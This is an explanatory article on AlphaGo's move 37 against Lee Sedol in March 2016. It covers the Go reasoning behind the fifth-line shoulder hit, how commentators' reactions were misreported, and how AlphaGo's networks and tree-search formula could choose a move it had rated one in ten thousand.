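# AlphaGo's move 37, AlphaZero, and machine moves that experts first take for mistakes

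## Which program played the move, and what must a newcomer know about Go?

Move 37 was the 37th stone played in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo is a program that the London company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, and Lee, a South Korean professional, is one of the strongest players in Go's history. AlphaGo played the move as Black, and one commentator took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move later became a standard example of a machine move that experts first doubted and then admired.

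AlphaGo played move 37, though people often attribute it to AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero in December 2017, almost twenty-one months after the game in Seoul. In the paper's Go match, AlphaZero played another program, not a human.

One likely source of the mix-up is MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), an interview with David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo. The interviewer named AlphaGo when asking about a brilliant move that human observers "initially thought was a mistake". However, the headline, the introduction and the next question all concern AlphaZero, so a hasty reader could easily attribute the move to the wrong program. The word "mistake" is the interviewer's; Silver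 answered that the move surprised everyone, including the program's makers. DeepMind's page about the program, *AlphaGo*, also lists Move 37 among AlphaGo's inventive moves in the match.

It matters which program played Move 37 because the two programs learned differently. AlphaGo first learned from games between humans, while AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules. When Silver called learning from scratch "almost the essence of creativity" in the same interview, he was speaking of AlphaZero. AlphaGo played Move 37, so the move is evidence about a mixed method, not about what a machine can find with no human examples.

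### The match and the people

Go professionals hold ranks from 1 to 9 dan, and Lee Sedol held the highest. He had turned professional at twelve, won 18 international titles and was known for unconventional play. Before the match, he predicted he would win in a landslide.

The five games ran from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each side had two hours of thinking time, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game to Lee. All five games ended in resignation, so there are no final scores to show the winning margins. Besides move 37, another odd-looking move came early in game five. Google's report on the match, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), mentions that it looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

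Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the reigning European champion, lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015. He then became an adviser to the AlphaGo team, so he had a tie to the program when he attended the match in Seoul. His admiration for Move 37 did much to make it famous. He also co-authored DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

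Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, gave the live English commentary with Chris Garlock, editor of the *American Go E-Journal*, and later reviewed the games for the American Go Association. He had found AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui "really too orthodox", and he saw nothing original in its first game against Lee. In the second game, he noticed unconventional moves that put Lee under pressure from the start, and move 37 surprised him.

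### Five programs, two ways of learning

Four terms are enough to tell DeepMind's programs apart. Imitation learning, which DeepMind's papers call supervised learning, trains a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) to predict what human experts would do. Reinforcement learning has a system try actions and adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, which in Go means winning. Self-play is training in which a program plays against copies of itself. An engine is a game-playing program that people use as an opponent or to analyse positions, such as KataGo for Go or Stockfish for chess.

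"AlphaGo" was the name of both a project and a program, and the program changed between its public appearances. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the versions separate names in the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They called the version that played Move 37 AlphaGo Lee.

| Program | Date | Best-known result | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
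| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | Learned from human games first, then from self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Had larger networks and learned to judge positions from the full program's games against itself |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 to May 2017 | Beat professionals 60–0 online and Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 | Used the newer design of AlphaGo Zero but still began with human games |
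| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Used no human games |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Beat leading programs in chess, shogi and Go | Applied one method to all three games |

The table gives match dates for the first three programs and publication dates for the last two. AlphaGo Master first appeared unannounced. According to *AlphaGo*, an online archive of the program's games, it played on two Go servers under the names Magist and Master from 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017.

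DeepMind moved gradually from imitating human play to pure self-play. In AlphaGo Fan, the network that judges positions had learned from games that another network, the one that proposes moves, played against itself. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind replaced those with fast games that AlphaGo itself played, and repeated the procedure several times. Silver and colleagues describe this in the AlphaGo Zero paper as a first step towards learning from nothing. By March 2016, the program had already learned a good deal from its own games, but its training had still started with human play.

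AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play without human games. To test what difference this made, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players on KGS, an internet Go server. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero needed less than 24 hours of training to beat the program that used it. Predicting experts' moves is a different skill from playing well, and the researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

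How much of the later programs' strength came from giving up human examples is another matter. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, explain its power by its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. The ratings in the paper complicate that explanation. They use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

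- AlphaGo Fan: 3,144
- AlphaGo Lee: 3,739
- AlphaGo Master: 4,858
- AlphaGo Zero: 5,185

AlphaGo Master began with human games, yet it was rated more than 1,100 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero was rated only about 330 points above Master. Most of the improvement after the Lee Sedol match therefore seems to have come from the better networks and training procedure that Master and Zero shared, though the programs also differed in other ways and the comparison is rough.

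By the same ratings, the program that chose Move 37 was stronger than the best humans of its day but far weaker than the program DeepMind had nineteen months later. Its choice was therefore not necessarily the best move, and stronger programs can check it.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. AlphaZero was only a modest advance in Go, winning 60 games and losing 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It became famous for its results in chess.

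### The Go behind the move

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black moves first, so White receives extra points in compensation, 7.5 in this match. Stones don't move after they are placed, and they leave the board only when captured. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. A player captures a single stone or a whole group by filling every empty point next to it along the lines.

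Players try to gain territory, meaning empty points surrounded by their own stones. Under the Chinese rules used in Seoul, a player's score is the number of those points plus the number of the player's stones left on the board. Surrounding an area takes the fewest stones in a corner, where two edges of the board help enclose it. It takes more along a side, where only one edge helps, and the most in the centre, where there are no edges. Players usually take the corners first, then the sides, then the centre.

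Along a side, the distance from the edge matters most. Players number the lines inwards from the edge, which is the first line. Most opening moves go on the third or fourth line, because a stone on the second secures very little and a stone on the fifth leaves enough room between it and the edge for the opponent to play on the third. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, a post from April 2017, quotes a saying among Go players that the fourth line brings influence, the third territory and the second only defeat. Influence is the effect that stones have on the area around them. For example, a solid row of stones facing the centre surrounds nothing yet, but it helps in any nearby fight.

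A shoulder hit exploits this difference in height. Go Magic's *Katatsuki*, a glossary entry under the move's Japanese name, defines it as a move diagonally next to an opponent's stone, usually meant to reduce that stone's potential rather than attack it directly. The new stone goes on the side towards the centre and presses the enemy stone down towards the edge. Usually the enemy stone is on the third line and the shoulder hit is on the fourth. If the defender then pushes along the third line, each further stone secures about two points, the empty intersections between it and the edge. The attacker gets a row of stones on the fourth line, facing the centre, and players regard this as a reasonable trade.

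Move 37 was a shoulder hit played one line higher than usual. Go records name each point by a letter for the column and a number for the row. Lee's previous stone was at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo played at P10, one column nearer the centre and one row down, on the fifth line.

White could now push along the fourth line, starting at Q10, with Black extending alongside on the fifth. Each further white stone would have three empty points between it and the edge, instead of the two it would have on the third line. A run of six stones would make 18 points rather than 12. White would also gain influence, since that is normally why players choose the fourth line. Black would get a wall facing the centre, where territory is hardest to make. By the usual reckoning, Black seems to give White 50% more territory in return for a wall of uncertain value.

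That calculation leaves out the rest of the board. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the day of the game, connects the shoulder hit with two earlier black moves, the 15th and the 29th. In his reading, Move 37 made the whole arrangement work, and Black even ended up with ten points of territory there. If he is right, the move did more than trade points along the right side.

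Human players had let opponents have territory on the fourth line before. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a discussion of the game on a Go forum, the player Robert Jasiek pointed to Masaki Takemiya, a Japanese 9-dan professional who had played reducing moves as high as the sixth line, conceding fourth-line territory while he built a huge centre. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of AlphaGo's move.

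In later games, AlphaGo also broke the saying in the opposite direction, by playing closer to the edge. DeepMind describes one game in which the program, as Black, played six stones along the second line, the line of "only defeat". Those stones gained four points of territory and gave White both strength and influence. But they also kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo gradually reduced White's influence until it had a winning position.

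## What happened on 10 March 2016, and who called the move a mistake?

The second game began at 1 p.m. on Thursday 10 March 2016, at the Four Seasons hotel in Seoul. After losing the first game the day before, Lee lowered his estimate of his own chances to 50%, according to RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo beat a Go world champion*, and he played the second game more cautiously. Before the match, professionals had judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan Hui. They gave it only a 5–10% chance of winning each game against Lee, according to Haikara's *Behind scenes Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Lee's defeat had shaken that view, but a strange move by AlphaGo could still look to them like a sign of weakness.

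### The stone at P10

AlphaGo had already broken with custom several times that afternoon. At move 13 it built a position at the top of the board. Kierulf pointed out that professionals would first have extended along the bottom. Move 15 was a forcing move that players usually save for much later.

Lee then played move 36 at Q11 to claim the right side. Redmond expected Black to answer at P7. The computer scientist Ken Regan explained in a blog post the next day, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), that P7 would have supported Black's stones in the lower right and prepared a later move to R8 to dispute White's claim to the side.

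AlphaGo played P10 instead, towards the end of the first hour. The move is usually numbered 37, which counts the stones of both players. *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes a report that calls it AlphaGo's 19th move, which counts only Black's stones.

Regan was watching live, and at first he took P10 for a beginner's move because it seemed to let White firm up the whole right side by pushing at Q10. Lee instead played P11, directly above AlphaGo's new stone. Regan thought Lee felt he had to defend the upper part of the board.

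White never got the large territory that the move appeared to offer. Late in the game, Black forced Lee's boundary back to the points from S10 to S7, two lines nearer the edge than a white wall from Q10 to Q7 would have been. Over those four rows, a wall on the Q line has 12 points behind it and one on the S line has four. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that Black was winning by only a few points when Lee resigned, so a difference of eight was large. But Lee's stone at P11 was also worth something, and Black would hardly have let White build the wall on the Q line undisturbed.

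### Where Lee was

In the best-known version of the story, Lee saw the stone, stood up and left the room in shock. Redmond guessed that he had gone to wash his face and recover. Two days later, Blay's *Some questions after move 37* (2016) reported that Lee had reacted by leaving and had not come back to make his next move for 15 minutes.

Greg Kohs's documentary *AlphaGo* puts the events in a different order. Garlock's report on the premiere, *AlphaGo film finds the humanity in the code* (American Go E-Journal, 2017), singles out a long shot from above of Lee smoking on an empty terrace while AlphaGo, "oblivious to the presence or absence of its opponent", plays move 37. If that is right, Lee went out for a cigarette before the stone was on the board, so the move can't have been why he left.

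The scene doesn't prove the order of events, because a film editor can join shots taken minutes apart. It is still better evidence than Redmond's remark, because Kohs had footage of Lee outside, while the commentators could see only that he was gone and had to guess why.

Lee's long think is better documented, though accounts of its length vary from about 12 minutes to nearly 15. Regan put it at more than 15 of the 95 minutes Lee had left. The figures may differ because some include all the time Lee lost on his clock and others only the time he spent looking at the board. His clock started when AlphaGo's move was complete, whether or not he was in the room.

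By Regan's figures, Lee used about a sixth of his remaining time on the reply. He later played the last quarter of the game in overtime, and Regan thought he stumbled because he was short of time. At the end, Lee was in his final overtime period and AlphaGo was in its first.

### What the commentators said

On the English broadcast, Redmond laid out the moves on a demonstration board and discussed them with Garlock. One viewer described the arrangement years later in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. In televised Go, a professional explains the game and a co-host asks the questions the audience would ask. Normally the professional's judgment stands because nobody stronger is there to correct it.

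This time, the viewer recalled, Redmond put the stone at P10 and then moved it elsewhere, thinking that whoever had entered the move must have clicked on the wrong point. Regan had the same impression at the time and wrote that Redmond thought it was a "mis-transmission".

AlphaGo did play move 37. Redmond called it very surprising and said he didn't know whether it was good or bad. Garlock said with a chuckle, "I thought it was a mistake."

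Many retellings attribute Garlock's line to Redmond. A web page called *Move 37* prints it under Redmond's name and rank, and wrongly places the stone at K10, the centre of the board and far from Lee's stone. A DevPulse blog post, also called *Move 37*, combines the two men's remarks into a single quotation from Redmond and says Lee won the first game, which he lost.

The error matters because Redmond held the highest professional rank, 9-dan. If he had called the move a mistake, one of the best-qualified people present would have misjudged it. Garlock edited a Go magazine, and his job on the broadcast was to ask questions. Redmond first doubted that AlphaGo had played there at all, and then withheld judgement.

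Writers began to blur the difference almost at once. On 12 March, Blay invited readers to watch the reaction of "the commentators who think it must be a mistake", attributing one man's remark to several people. The same day, Quartz reported that the move was so unexpected that "some thought it must be a glitch", without saying who. By then it was hard to tell whether the supposed mistake was a fault in the program, an error by its operators or a misjudgement of the game.

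### Three kinds of doubt

Garlock's sentence is ambiguous. He may have meant that AlphaGo had played badly. But he used the past tense and spoke just after Redmond had taken the stone for an input error, so he may equally have meant that he too had thought the stone was in the wrong place.

It was reasonable to suspect an error in relaying the move, because Huang had to read AlphaGo's move and place the stone correctly, and someone then had to pass the move on to the broadcast before it reached Redmond's board. While the game was still fresh, a member of the Go forum that hosted *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* joked about Huang realising halfway through that he had misplaced a stone. The suspicion reflected how unlikely P10 looked to a strong player, not a judgement of the move's quality, and it ended once the broadcasters knew that the stone really was at P10.

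Regan at first thought the move gave away too much because it let White secure the side. His reason follows from what Go players learn about the edge of the board, and he openly admitted that the move had caught him off guard. The LessWrong viewer remembered that the commentators and others first suspected a misclick, then did not understand the move, then judged it much as Regan had, saying that such moves were known to be bad, and finally accepted it.

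Redmond's uncertainty is more revealing than either, because he would normally have had an opinion within seconds. The main developer of KataGo, a strong amateur player, suggested a reason for it in the same LessWrong discussion. Move 37 starts no sharp fight that a player could calculate to the end, and the likely replies and the shapes they lead to are all fairly obvious. Reading further ahead would not have given Redmond an answer, because the hard part is judging whether those shapes will turn out to be useful 50 or 100 moves later, given everything else on the board. Professionals make such judgments by intuition, and in 2016 they had never had to judge this exchange in this kind of position.

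### Fan Hui and the Chinese professionals

Fan Hui changed his mind fastest. He told a reporter in Seoul that the move had seemed odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he said. "I've never seen a human play this move." He repeated the word "beautiful" several times.

Unlike Redmond, Fan Hui explained the move by the position, saying that the new stone made better use of the old ones. His account has two weaknesses as evidence. He gave it after AlphaGo had won, so nobody can check what he thought in those ten seconds. He had also been working with the program for about five months, which gave him a better feel for its style and a reason to trust it. The move was much harder to read for someone without that experience. RealKM's article claims that the move's cleverness was "immediately apparent", but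 this doesn't fit Redmond's and Regan's reactions, or even Fan Hui's first thought.

Another story, that the Chinese 9-dan professional Gu Li and some colleagues laughed at the move, is hearsay from the same-day forum discussion. A forum member with the username Shenoute had seen comments about a move that made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh. Shenoute didn't name the commenters, and had to ask the forum whether the move was the shoulder hit. Another member assumed that it was, and replied that Gu Li and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism.

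In Shenoute's version, which may not be true, the professionals rated the move as one a 4- or 5-dan professional would play. That would be a put-down for a program playing Lee Sedol, but it doesn't mean they thought the move was a blunder, because a professional of that rank is still far stronger than nearly everyone who plays Go.

### How the verdict turned

Opinion began to shift the same day. On the forum, a British 4-dan amateur counted the P10 shoulder hit among AlphaGo's "brilliant moves". Kierulf, one of the few early admirers to give a reason, called it creative in his post that day and connected it to Black's earlier stones.

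At the press conference, Lee spoke about the whole game. "Yesterday I was surprised but today it's more than that — I am speechless," he said, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). He called it a very clear loss and said he had never felt he was leading. The British Go Association also quoted him as saying that AlphaGo had played a "near-perfect game". According to the same report, Redmond said AlphaGo had made dangerous-looking moves work. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, was pleased that the program had played "some quite surprising and beautiful moves, according to the commentators".

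Redmond's comments for Google were equally warm and general. He saw "a great beauty to the opening" and called the game innovative. He said more on 11 March, when he and Garlock went over the first two games for the American Go E-Journal's *Go News* (2016). He called the second game "exquisite", but on move 37 he focused on how surprising it was and how the program had found it, including a programmer's discovery that AlphaGo had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. He did not explain what Black gained from P10 or compare it with P7, the move he had expected.

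The people who praised move 37 may all have been right, but their assessments were not independent. Hassabis relied on the commentators' judgment that the moves were beautiful, and Redmond relied on a DeepMind programmer for the number that made this one remarkable. Maddison later told Haikara that move 37 challenged accepted Go wisdom, and he cited Redmond.

DeepMind gave the move more attention on 12 March, when the broadcast of the third game opened with a long discussion of P10, in which a member of the AlphaGo team explained how it had come about. By then Quartz was calling the move "pivotal", and Blay thought it symbolized the whole event. After the fourth game, on 13 March, the Korean professional Song Taegon told Google that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad.

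### Analysis or result?

AlphaGo's win did much to persuade people that move 37 was good, though it proves little about the move. Another 174 stones followed, and a player can win after a poor move or lose after an excellent one. Some of the reporting from Seoul still openly treated the victory as proof of the move's value.

The people who followed the game also didn't agree that move 37 was the turning point. Regan wrote that the move, P10, "did not win the game", and cited an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, when he played a few slack moves and AlphaGo subtly built up an advantage. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, another 9-dan, blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime. Lee himself felt that he had never led, which suggests otherwise but doesn't single out move 37 either.

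The move may have helped AlphaGo regardless of its quality, because a baffling move can use up a human opponent's time and shake their composure. Regan called it a blow "in human terms" and compared it with the chess champion Garry Kasparov's match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Regan calculates that Kasparov played 200 rating points below his usual form in that match. Lee spent a quarter of an hour on AlphaGo's move, and if Yoo is right, he lost the game when he was short of time.

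Redmond was evidently willing to criticize AlphaGo even when it won, which makes his admiration for the second game more credible. AlphaGo also won the fifth game, yet he told Google that its play at move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to one it had made when it lost the fourth game. But his admiration was for the second game as a whole, and he never explained in his published comments that week why P10 was a good move.

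The move was hard to judge partly because nobody in March 2016 had a stronger player than AlphaGo to ask. Hassabis said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midpoint of the game, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Regan noted that chess programs had found many errors in classic commentaries, and wondered who could check the human opinions of this game "besides AlphaGo". Six months later, DeepMind released a long commentary on all five games by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, another Chinese 9-dan. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) reported that it included the assessments AlphaGo had made during play. The professionals had far more time than Redmond had on air, but they still had no stronger player than AlphaGo to consult about its moves.

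## How did AlphaGo come to choose a move it thought no human would play?

AlphaGo estimated how likely a human was to play each legal move, and its estimate for P10 was about one in ten thousand. It used these estimates to decide which moves to examine first. To decide which move to play, it looked ahead through many possible continuations and estimated Black's chance of winning in each. It could still choose an unlikely move if the search reached that move and the results were good.

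*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published six weeks before the match, describes how AlphaGo chose its moves. It covers the version that beat Fan Hui, but the one that played Lee worked in much the same way.

### What AlphaGo learned before the match

A policy network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first policy network purely by imitation, on 160,000 games from the KGS server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on its amateur scale. The games supplied about 30 million positions, each paired with the move the player chose, and training adjusted the network to give those moves higher probabilities. On positions it had not seen, the most accurate version's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other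 research groups. In matches, DeepMind used a smaller, faster network that scored about 55%.

A second policy network started as a copy of the imitation network and then improved by reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself, picked at random from a growing pool so that it would not learn to beat only its latest version. Training made the network's moves from a game more probable after a win, scored as +1, and less probable after a loss, scored as −1. After about 1.3 million games, played in one day, it beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time.

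The value network estimates who will win from a position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.1 means a 55% chance of winning. When DeepMind trained the network on complete human games, it memorised their results instead of learning to evaluate new positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. The team therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each.

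In each of those games, the imitation network chose the moves for both sides up to a random point. The program then played one legal move at random, and the second, stronger policy network finished the game. The value network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move. Every position it trained on therefore included a stone placed at random. Most of those stones must have been bad, and the network had to learn how bad. But it was also trained to evaluate stones in places where humans seldom play, which is relevant to move 37.

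The last part was a much cruder policy that could finish a game very quickly. It looked only at small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate move, and it predicted the human's move just 24% of the time. But it needed only two millionths of a second to choose a move, while the policy network needed three thousandths. AlphaGo used it for playouts, which the researchers call rollouts. In a playout, the program plays both sides from some position to the end of the game and records who won. One playout is very weak evidence about the position, but the average of thousands is a useful estimate.

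### How the search joined the parts

AlphaGo's search builds a tree of possible futures. The trunk is the position on the board, and each branch is a legal move. For every branch, the program stores the move's prior, the number of times the search has visited it and the average result of those visits. It then repeats a short cycle many times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the branch that scores highest under a selection rule, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
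2. It evaluates that position with the value network and with one playout, and gives the two equal weight.
3. It adds the result to the average of every move along the path and increases their visit counts.
4. When a move has had more than about 40 visits, it adds the position after that move to the tree, and the policy network gives each legal reply a prior.

When the time for the move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. It doesn't choose the one with the highest average, because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck.

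AlphaGo took its priors from the imitation network, although the second policy network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the whole program played better this way. They suggest that humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning favours the single best one. A search needs several candidates to compare. The stronger network contributed indirectly, through the games used to train the value network.

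AlphaGo's search tree had a branch for every legal move, however small its prior. The priors steered the search very strongly towards some moves but didn't rule any out. If AlphaGo had discarded improbable moves, it would never have looked at P10. Some earlier Go programs used progressive widening, which starts with a few likely moves and gradually admits others, but AlphaGo did not. Short accounts of AlphaGo can make the priors sound like a filter, as when Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the system "considered only the most potentially fruitful paths".

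### What had changed by March 2016

Besides training the value network on the full program's own games, DeepMind made several changes before the Lee match, which Silver and colleagues list in the AlphaGo Zero paper. The networks had 256 filters (learned pattern detectors) in each layer instead of 192, and they trained for longer. The program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, instead of 176 graphics chips, so it could evaluate positions faster.

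The researchers mention no change in where the priors came from, so the imitation network presumably still supplied them in Seoul. They also don't give the search settings for the Lee match, so the example that follows uses those from the Fan Hui match. The version that played move 37 may have used different ones.

### The selection rule, with numbers

At each step down the tree, AlphaGo chooses the move with the largest value of

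**Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)**

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is its prior, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of visits to the move. The constant c, which Silver and colleagues set to 5, controls how much the program explores.

The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. It is larger for moves with a high prior. It shrinks as a move collects visits, because n is in the denominator, and grows slowly while the search explores other moves, because N keeps rising. After enough visits, the bonus hardly matters and the choice depends on Q.

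For an untried move with a prior of one in ten thousand, c · P is 0.0005 and n is 0, so the bonus is 0.0005 · √N. The bonus is 0.005 after 100 visits to the position, 0.05 after 10,000, and 0.1 after 40,000.

Whether a bonus of 0.1 is enough depends on the other moves' scores. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 0.3, has received half of the 40,000 visits and has an average result of 0.085, which means a 54% chance of winning. Its bonus has shrunk to 0.015, so its total score is 0.1. If no other move scores higher and an untried move starts with a Q of 0, the improbable move matches the favourite's score at 40,000 visits and the search tries it for the first time.

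Now suppose the results after this move average 0.2, a 60% chance of winning. One visit halves its bonus to 0.05, but its score is now 0.25, far above the favourite's 0.1, so the program keeps picking it. By the hundredth visit the bonus is down to about 0.001, but the average of 0.2 is enough to keep the move's score above the favourite's. The favourite stays at 20,000 visits, and this move overtakes it when the position has had a little over 60,000 visits in all. If the search stops after that, AlphaGo plays this move.

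The 40,000 depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Visits to the position before the first look |
|---|---|
| None | 40,000 |
| The untried move starts level with the favourite, at 0.085 | 6,000 |
| The untried move starts at −1, as if it lost the game | 4.7 million |
| Black is slightly behind, and the favourite averages −0.1 | 700 |
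| Black is further ahead, and the favourite averages 0.2 | 172,000 |
| The prior is one in 500 | 500 |
| The prior is one in a million | 290 million |

The starting value of an untried move is the least certain of the ordinary settings. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues explicitly set it to 0. The 2016 paper starts the move's total and visit count at zero, which strictly leaves its average undefined. Zero is the natural reading, but it makes the program try new moves much sooner when it rates its position as losing. Every move it has already tried then has a negative average, so the untried ones look better.

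The last two rows of the table account for an adjustment AlphaGo made to the policy network's probabilities before using them in the search. It used a setting called the softmax temperature, which makes a set of probabilities more even or more lopsided. Silver and colleagues give its value as 0.67. By the usual definition, a temperature below 1 favours the likely moves even more, and would turn one in ten thousand into roughly one in a million. But they write the setting as an exponent, and 0.0001 to the power of 0.67 is about one in 500. Both figures are rough, since the program would then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The one in ten thousand may also already include the adjustment, in which case the original example needs no correction.

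The formula shows that AlphaGo could find such a move, but it can't be used to estimate when the search first tried it, even to within a factor of a thousand. The program could run a long search. Each processor thread could run about 1,000 playouts a second from an empty board, and the larger version of the 2015 program used 1,202 processors. With one thread on each, the program could run at most about 1.2 million playouts a second. At a hundredth of that rate, the search would make 40,000 visits in less than four seconds. The 290 million visits in the last row would take four minutes even at the full rate.

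### Luck, and help for late starters

The worked example assumes that every visit to the new move returns 0.2, but a real playout returns +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Suppose the value network rates the new position at 0.2. If the first playout is a win, the average of the rating and the result is 0.6, and the search visits the move again immediately. If the playout is a loss, the average is −0.4, and the bonus has to make up the larger gap between the new move's value and the favourite's. With the same favourite as in the example, the search would not visit the move again until the position had about 3.8 million visits.

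The search also examines a move fairly shallowly during the move's first 40 or so visits. The value network evaluates each position only once, so later visits add new playouts but no new network estimate. The program starts to compare the opponent's replies only when it adds the position after the move to the tree. The estimated value of a move that looked good at first can then fall, because the search concentrates on the strongest replies.

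Several features of AlphaGo gave it more time to examine moves it had at first neglected. It extended its search whenever the most visited move was not the one with the highest average value, as happens when a neglected move turns out well. It also kept the relevant part of the search tree from one turn to the next and went on searching while its opponent was thinking. If it had expected Lee to play Q11, it could have begun to examine P10 before he played there.

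Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, asks whether the program could have missed the move. A second AlphaGo, trained afresh, might well have chosen something else, because training involves chance at many points. Bailey thinks even the same trained program might not have repeated the move, and found nothing in the 2016 paper to suggest that the search evaluates every legal move. Under the selection rule, an untried move's bonus grows without limit as N rises, so a search that never stopped would eventually try every move, but one with a time limit may not.

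The search itself also involves chance, because the playouts are random and the program turns or mirrors each position at random before a network evaluates it. One lost playout at the wrong moment could have delayed P10 considerably. DeepMind could have measured how often the same program would play P10 by rerunning the search from the same position with the same time, but neither of its two papers reports such a test.

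### What "one in ten thousand" measures

After the match, Google stated that move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". That is accurate for players like those the imitation network learned from, but it was not an estimate for a professional with two hours on the clock, let alone for Lee Sedol. The network learned from strong players on an internet server, and more than a third of their games were handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones.

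The probability was still very low. About 325 points on the board were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have been about thirty times as likely to play P10 as a strong player was, by the network's estimate. When Silver and colleagues published a picture of the network's probabilities for one position, they printed only those above one in a thousand, which is ten times the probability of P10.

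Humans can play moves this improbable more often than once in ten thousand turns, because many such moves may be available at once. If a hundred empty points each have a probability of one in ten thousand, players will choose one of them about once in every hundred moves, or roughly once per player in a long game. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is clearly a round number, since Google gave the same one for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game.

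The figure estimates how likely a human was to play the move, though people easily mistake it for a judgement of the move's quality. The imitation network was trained only on which moves people chose, not on who won. Its probabilities therefore reflect quality only as far as strong players tend to choose good moves. If those players share a habit, such as avoiding shoulder hits on the fifth line, the network learns it whether or not it is sound. KataGo, which learned from self-play, gives P10 a much higher prior.

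AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most, which by the end was P10. The one-in-ten-thousand figure was not AlphaGo's own chance of playing the move. It held P10 back at the start of the search but no longer affected the choice by the end. Bailey ends by suggesting that the program's creativity comes down to sampling from probability distributions, which makes P10 sound like luck, but AlphaGo picked moves at random in its playouts, not when choosing its actual move.

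### Search or judgement?

After the game, Silver looked up the move in the program's log. By his account, AlphaGo initially rated a professional as very unlikely to play there, then overrode this "initial guide" as it searched deeper. The selection rule allows this. But searching deeper only helps if the evaluations at the end of each path are good, and in his summary, Silver doesn't say what made P10 look good. It may have been the value network's estimate of the position, the playouts, or something that emerged only after the search worked through White's replies.

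Bailey credits the value network. The playout policy had learned from human games, so Bailey argues that the move's high value must have come from self-play, and the value network was the part trained on self-play. The first step of that argument is weak, because a playout from P10 begins with the stone already on the board. The playout policy never has to choose the move, only to continue the game. If the stone is useful, Black will win more of the playouts, however unlikely a human was to play it.

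The 2016 experiments are also a reason not to ignore the playouts. Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program and had the variants play in a tournament on a single machine with about five seconds a move.

| Variant of the 2015 program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Search with the value network, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with playouts, no value network | 2,416 |
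| Search with both | 2,890 |

Adding a search greatly improved play with either kind of evaluation. The program was stronger with playouts alone than with the value network alone, and stronger still with both, which suggests that each caught errors the other made. These results are averages over whole games, though, so they are weak evidence about any single move. The program in Seoul also had a better value network, and by the time of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind had dropped playouts entirely.

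The nature of the move is a better argument for Bailey's conclusion. As KataGo's developer observed, P10 is hard to find because its long-term use is hard to judge, not because it requires reading far ahead. Playouts reach the end of the game, but their moves are so crude that a subtle advantage can easily get lost on the way. The value network is meant to judge quiet positions, and was probably essential here.

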